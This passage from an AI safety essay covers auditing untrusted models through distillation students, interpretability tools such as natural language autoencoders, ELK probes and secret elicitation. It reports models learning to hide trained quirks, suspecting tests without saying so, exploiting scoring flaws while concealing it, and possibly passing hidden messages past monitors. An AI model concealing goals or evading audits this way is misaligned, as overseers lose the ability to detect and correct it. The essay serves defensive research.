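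The third prompt might lead a model with no secret to invent one, so the team also trained a control student on answers from a harmless teacher. For 12 of the 14 quirks, the control appeared to confess at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, an urge to make users emotionally attached and a habit of self-promotion, it appeared to confess up to 16.5% of the time, compared with 100% and 97% for the students of teachers with those quirks. The prompt caused most of these false confessions by leading the model to invent goals such as keeping users engaged.

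Students' answers were also more useful than teachers' to an auditor that hadn't been told the quirk, when it had only a few to read. Given three answers under the third prompt, a Claude model identified at least the topic of the quirk in 78% of trials with students and 38% with teachers. But given 50 answers, it described the exact behaviour more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%). Students' answers often revealed the topic of a quirk but were vague about the details. For example, they expressed concern for animal welfare but didn't mention withholding information.

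False alarms were common in this test. Given 50 answers under the third prompt, the auditor correctly concluded that the control student had no quirk only 18% of the time. A vague confession under pressure is therefore weak evidence of a hidden quirk. The staff should look for a specific claim that recurs across many questions and that a control student doesn't make.

The students probably didn't learn about the quirks from examples that displayed them. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on. Its student was trained only on single replies, which couldn't show this change, but still described the quirk more than 80% of the time under the third prompt. Removing every example that openly displayed a quirk also made no significant difference to the confession rates.

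For some quirks, confessions rose early in training and then fell. The team suspects that these students learned the quirk and then learned to hide it. Greenblatt had hoped for a similar period of honesty during training. A laboratory that audits only the finished student would miss such a period.

### Where the audit fails

A smaller student, Llama-3.1-8B, confessed much less, averaging 18% under the third prompt, below even the teachers' 22%. Size may not be the main reason, because the 8B model also has a different pretrained base from the teachers. Llama-3.1-70B, which shares the teachers' base but had different later training, reached 63%.

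The method also did badly when the teachers had been trained to hide their quirks with a different method, KTO, which uses answers labelled good or bad. These teachers confessed in only 0.3% of cases under the third prompt, and their students in 7%. Prasanna and colleagues think it more likely that the training damaged the teachers' awareness of their own quirks, leaving them little knowledge to pass on, than that it made them better at concealment. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text identified the quirk in 32% to 41% of cases for the original teachers but only 5% to 6% for these. The team isn't certain, and some of these students also showed the rise and fall that suggests they had learned to conceal.

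Across the original teachers, the tool's results correlated strongly with the students' confession rates (0.89 under the third prompt). Auditing a student might therefore reveal little that the staff couldn't learn by examining the teacher's internals.

A teacher with a backdoor is likely to escape detection too. If the trigger never appears in the prompts and the secret doesn't otherwise affect the teacher's computation, distillation may transfer nothing about the backdoor. When the team distilled one such model, the backdoor didn't pass to the student. This helps a laboratory that wants a clean student, but a clean audit of the student wouldn't show whether the teacher has a backdoor.

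### Choosing between exposure and safety

The best choice of student depends on whether it will be used to audit the teacher or be deployed. A student trained from the teacher's own pretrained model is more likely to reveal the teacher's hidden traits, but also more likely to inherit them. A student from another model family is safer to deploy, but it's harder to learn about the teacher by studying it. Deploying it still isn't completely safe, because students have picked up both simple preferences and blackmailing behaviour from teachers in other families. For example, Prasanna and colleagues' Llama student picked up its favourite animal from a Qwen teacher.

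Because of their results, they narrowed their original proposal of distilling the untrusted model into an unrelated weaker one. For an audit, they now suggest using a checkpoint of the untrusted model from before its reinforcement learning. This checkpoint shares the teacher's base and may be worse at recognising tests, since models acquire some of that skill during reinforcement learning. But the early checkpoint of a frontier model may already be able to deceive auditors, in which case the third premise of the double bind fails.

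A laboratory can train two students, one used only for auditing and one for real work. To make the audit student, it distils the untrusted model into the earlier checkpoint, using open-ended prompts and the full probabilities because both help traits pass to the student. The working student is a model from another family, trained on narrow technical answers with few distinct examples and whichever other defences preserve the skill. The disadvantage is that the double bind argument was about a single student. Even if the audit student reveals nothing, the working student may have inherited something, and its answers are probably less likely to reveal it, so the staff have to audit both.

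If the audit student repeatedly confesses to something specific that the control doesn't, the staff should stop using the working student and look for direct evidence against the teacher. If both students seem clean and the working student does badly on tests of its ability to deceive, the staff can reasonably use it as a trusted model for the skill it learned. If it does well on those tests, they should treat it as untrusted, even if its audit was clean.

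These rules assume that the teacher can't control what its text passes on. If it could, it might keep its secrets out of the audit student's data and put them into the working student's. Using the same technical answers in both sets would make this harder. So would not telling the teacher which set an answer is for, though it may be able to tell from the prompt. The experiments also used only models that don't write out their reasoning. If students learned to reason in hidden text, their teacher could pass on both its aims and the habit of concealing them, and the filter and the audit might both fail to detect this.

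## Reading knowledge from the model's internals

Every route so far uses something the untrusted model has written, so the model can influence what the laboratory receives. The staff could instead study the network itself. They would run it on inputs they choose, examine the numbers it computes internally, and try to work out what knowledge it contains about, say, protein folding.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) calls this approach *microscope AI*. The essay describes the views of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI working on *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work internally. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect what it had learned, and decide for themselves how to use that knowledge. They would never ask the model for advice or let it act. Olah compared an oracle to Google Translate, and a microscope to a tool that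 would give people access to all the knowledge of language inside it.

Staff who read knowledge from the model's internals don't rely on its answers, which could be selected to influence them. But they need interpretability good enough to teach them something new, which is harder than recognising a concept they already have. Olah thought that very strong interpretability was possible, but doubted that models used only as "microscopes", to be studied in this way, could compete with agents. He also guessed that networks' concepts become clearer as the networks approach human ability and then become alien beyond it, which is where the laboratory most wants to learn from them.

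Its model also differs from the one in the proposal, because reinforcement learning may have trained it to pursue goals as well as to predict. The model's activations exist only while it runs, so studying them requires running it in the same isolation as before. The staff also shouldn't reward the model for looking harmless when they examine it with their tools, because Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained this way might learn to fool them.

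### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best example of reading knowledge from a model's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for concepts that people didn't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

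They represented each concept as a direction $v$, a list with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying $v$ by the activations $z$, entry by entry, and adding up the results measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so each decision comes with a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. The team assumed that some concept explained the choice, and looked for it by solving

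$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values, sets most entries to zero. (As written, the conditions also allow a $v$ of all zeros, so a working version has to require some margin.) Suppose a layer has three activations, which are (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4) in the chosen line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 4) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen line higher both times, so the first activation is enough.

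The method worked on concepts that already had names. For strategic themes, the conditions held in 92% of positions the team had set aside. AlphaZero also got better at puzzles on a theme when the team strengthened that theme's direction inside the network, which is evidence that it uses the direction to choose moves.

Most of the directions the team found were familiar or useless, so they filtered them.

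1. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that the program learned late.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
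3. They tested for novelty by recording AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games. A concept passed if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

At those rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive the last two filters.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

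| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Puzzles in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24, though the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. All four received the lesson, so practice or an easier second set of puzzles could explain some or all of the gain. Their comments suggest that they learned something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

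The grandmasters never saw the directions. The researchers used them to select examples, and the players learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs of the program. The study is therefore not a pure case of microscope AI, and a laboratory that copied it with an untrusted model would still be relying partly on the model's outputs.

Chess is also an unusually easy case. Players can test an idea by continuing the game, and ratings measure their skill. Centuries of games record what people already know, and the search tree supplies rejected alternatives for comparison. Grandmasters can pick up an idea from a few examples without a verbal explanation. A laboratory looking for an unknown principle of protein folding has no comparable record of what biologists think, and might need months of experiments to test a single candidate.

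### When a probe finds what people believe

The staff may want something simpler than a new concept, such as whether the model represents a claim as true. To find out, they can use examples labelled by people to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond to explain why this is a problem. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and picks the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the network's internals may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, on cases that people understand, to read the internals and answer questions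 such as whether the diamond is still there.

Two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in that training: a *direct translator*, which reports what the network has worked out, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video fools people, and the training set contains no such cases. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even perfect labels don't help, because the AI scores just as well by saying what the questioner thinks is true as by telling the truth.

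The same thing can happen with a simple probe. Suppose one activation is +1 when the model represents a claim as true and −1 when it doesn't, and another is +2 or −2 depending on whether a person would believe the claim. The two activations always have the same sign in the training data, so a probe could rely on either. Training that keeps the weights as small as possible gives the activations weights of 0.2 and 0.4. For a false claim that people would believe, the probe then computes $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.6$ and classifies the claim as true. In the laboratory, the claim might be about a compound that appears to work because it interferes with the test.

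It is worth including harder cases too. Experts could investigate some with AI help until they know the truth, and staff could add old cases in which everyone was wrong until an experiment settled the matter. But a human simulator can still learn to predict what better-informed people would conclude. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, argues in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that training can give a model kinds of understanding that no investigation people could follow would reach with similar computing power. If so, there will always be some cases that experts can't resolve.

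Another reply is to favour the simpler or faster reporter, in the hope that reading off a conclusion takes less work than imitating a person's reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than a reporter that reads off the conclusion. It also rejects rewarding answers that vary with the network's internal state, because a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. These are worst-case arguments, so a probe may still work on a real model, but the staff can't confirm that it does from the probe's score on questions they can answer.

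The AlphaZero method avoids this problem because its labels come from the program's own choices. Some tools for language models also work without human labels.

### Secrets that a model denies

Researchers can test such tools by giving a model a secret and trying to find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

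- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
- One obeyed an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a simple encoding, but wouldn't reveal what the instruction was.
- One answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, but said it had no such information.

The secret word and the gender did not appear in the training data, so the models had to infer them. The team gave a smaller language model the output of one tool at a time and asked it to guess the secret. It had one guess for the word or the gender, and five for the instruction.

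Two of the tools read activations from a middle layer. The *logit lens* takes the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into a choice of word, and applies it early. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features are active on almost any text, so the team ranked them by

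$$\text{score} = (\text{average activation}) \times \log \frac{1}{\text{how often the feature is active}}$$

With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 13.8, while a feature with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 3.5.

Both tools helped the guesser more than simple baselines did, but *prefilling*, which takes less effort, did best in all three settings. In prefilling, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. This probably worked because the models had learned only to refuse direct questions. A model with its own reasons for secrecy might finish the sentence with a lie. The same doubt applies to fine-tuning as a way to recover hidden abilities, and it is the main reason to keep developing tools that read activations.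 Prefilling is still worth trying first, as long as the staff treat the output as the model's own claim, which may be false.

### Translating activations into text

Words and dictionary features give the reader only fragments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that writes paragraphs. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns a single list of activations $h$ into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and the *reconstructor* estimates $h$ from that text alone. Training rewards both parts for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about the activations.

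The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The team first trained both parts on summaries that another Claude model had written, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

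The tool has found information that was missing from the models' outputs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

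They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were about designing evaluations. The tool can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model wrote about it, partly because the team translated only 50 tokens from each long response.

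In another trial, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. One supposed flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. With the translations, agents could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the result depended on which layer the agents read, as translations from a later layer mentioned particular habits but never the scoring system behind them.

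### How a translation goes wrong

The reward covers only the reconstruction, so a text that contains false statements can still score well. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors, which further training didn't make rarer, and tried several ways to tell true claims from false ones.

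- They compared each claim with the text that the model had read. Broad themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details.
- They translated the activations at ten neighbouring tokens. Claims that came up repeatedly were more likely to be true.
- They deleted one claim at a time and measured the reconstruction again. Losing a true claim did more damage on average, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
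- They paraphrased the translations, shuffled their points and put them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the two parts probably weren't relying on a hidden code.

They also changed the translations to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the translation suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the translation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In a more convincing experiment, the team asked the model for an odd number but also showed it that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

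Even a tool that passes such tests can produce meaningless findings, so the staff should also run it on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without allowing for chance. Similarly, if the staff examine 10,000 features with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 100 will look meaningful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

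Testing is hardest for the claims the laboratory wants most. The staff can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but a claim that an enzyme needs zinc may appear in no text they have. Even an odd claim about the input is hard to rule out. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the tool, describes a translation that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. This is probably an error, but the model might have been representing dogs. The staff can use a translation as a hypothesis, then confirm it with an experiment or a proof.

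A further difficulty with an untrusted model is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may be honest even when the original isn't, since training rewards it for describing the activations fully. The Haiku trial supports this a little, because that verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the secret and still revealed it. But a translation has as much room for a hidden message as any other text the model might write. The paraphrase tests checked for a code between the two parts of the tool, and wouldn't have detected a message meant for the staff or for another model.

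Simpler tools are less prone to fabrication. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts in a middle layer through one fixed linear calculation. The lens doesn't produce explanations, so it can't produce a false one. Full translations also take about 500 tokens for each token of the model's text, so the team considers it impractical to cover transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

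### Where interpretability stands

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. This proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be feasible. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team now focuses on work that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

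The change is partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. For the laboratory, a worrying translation is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a harmless one doesn't justify trusting an answer that has failed or skipped its other checks.
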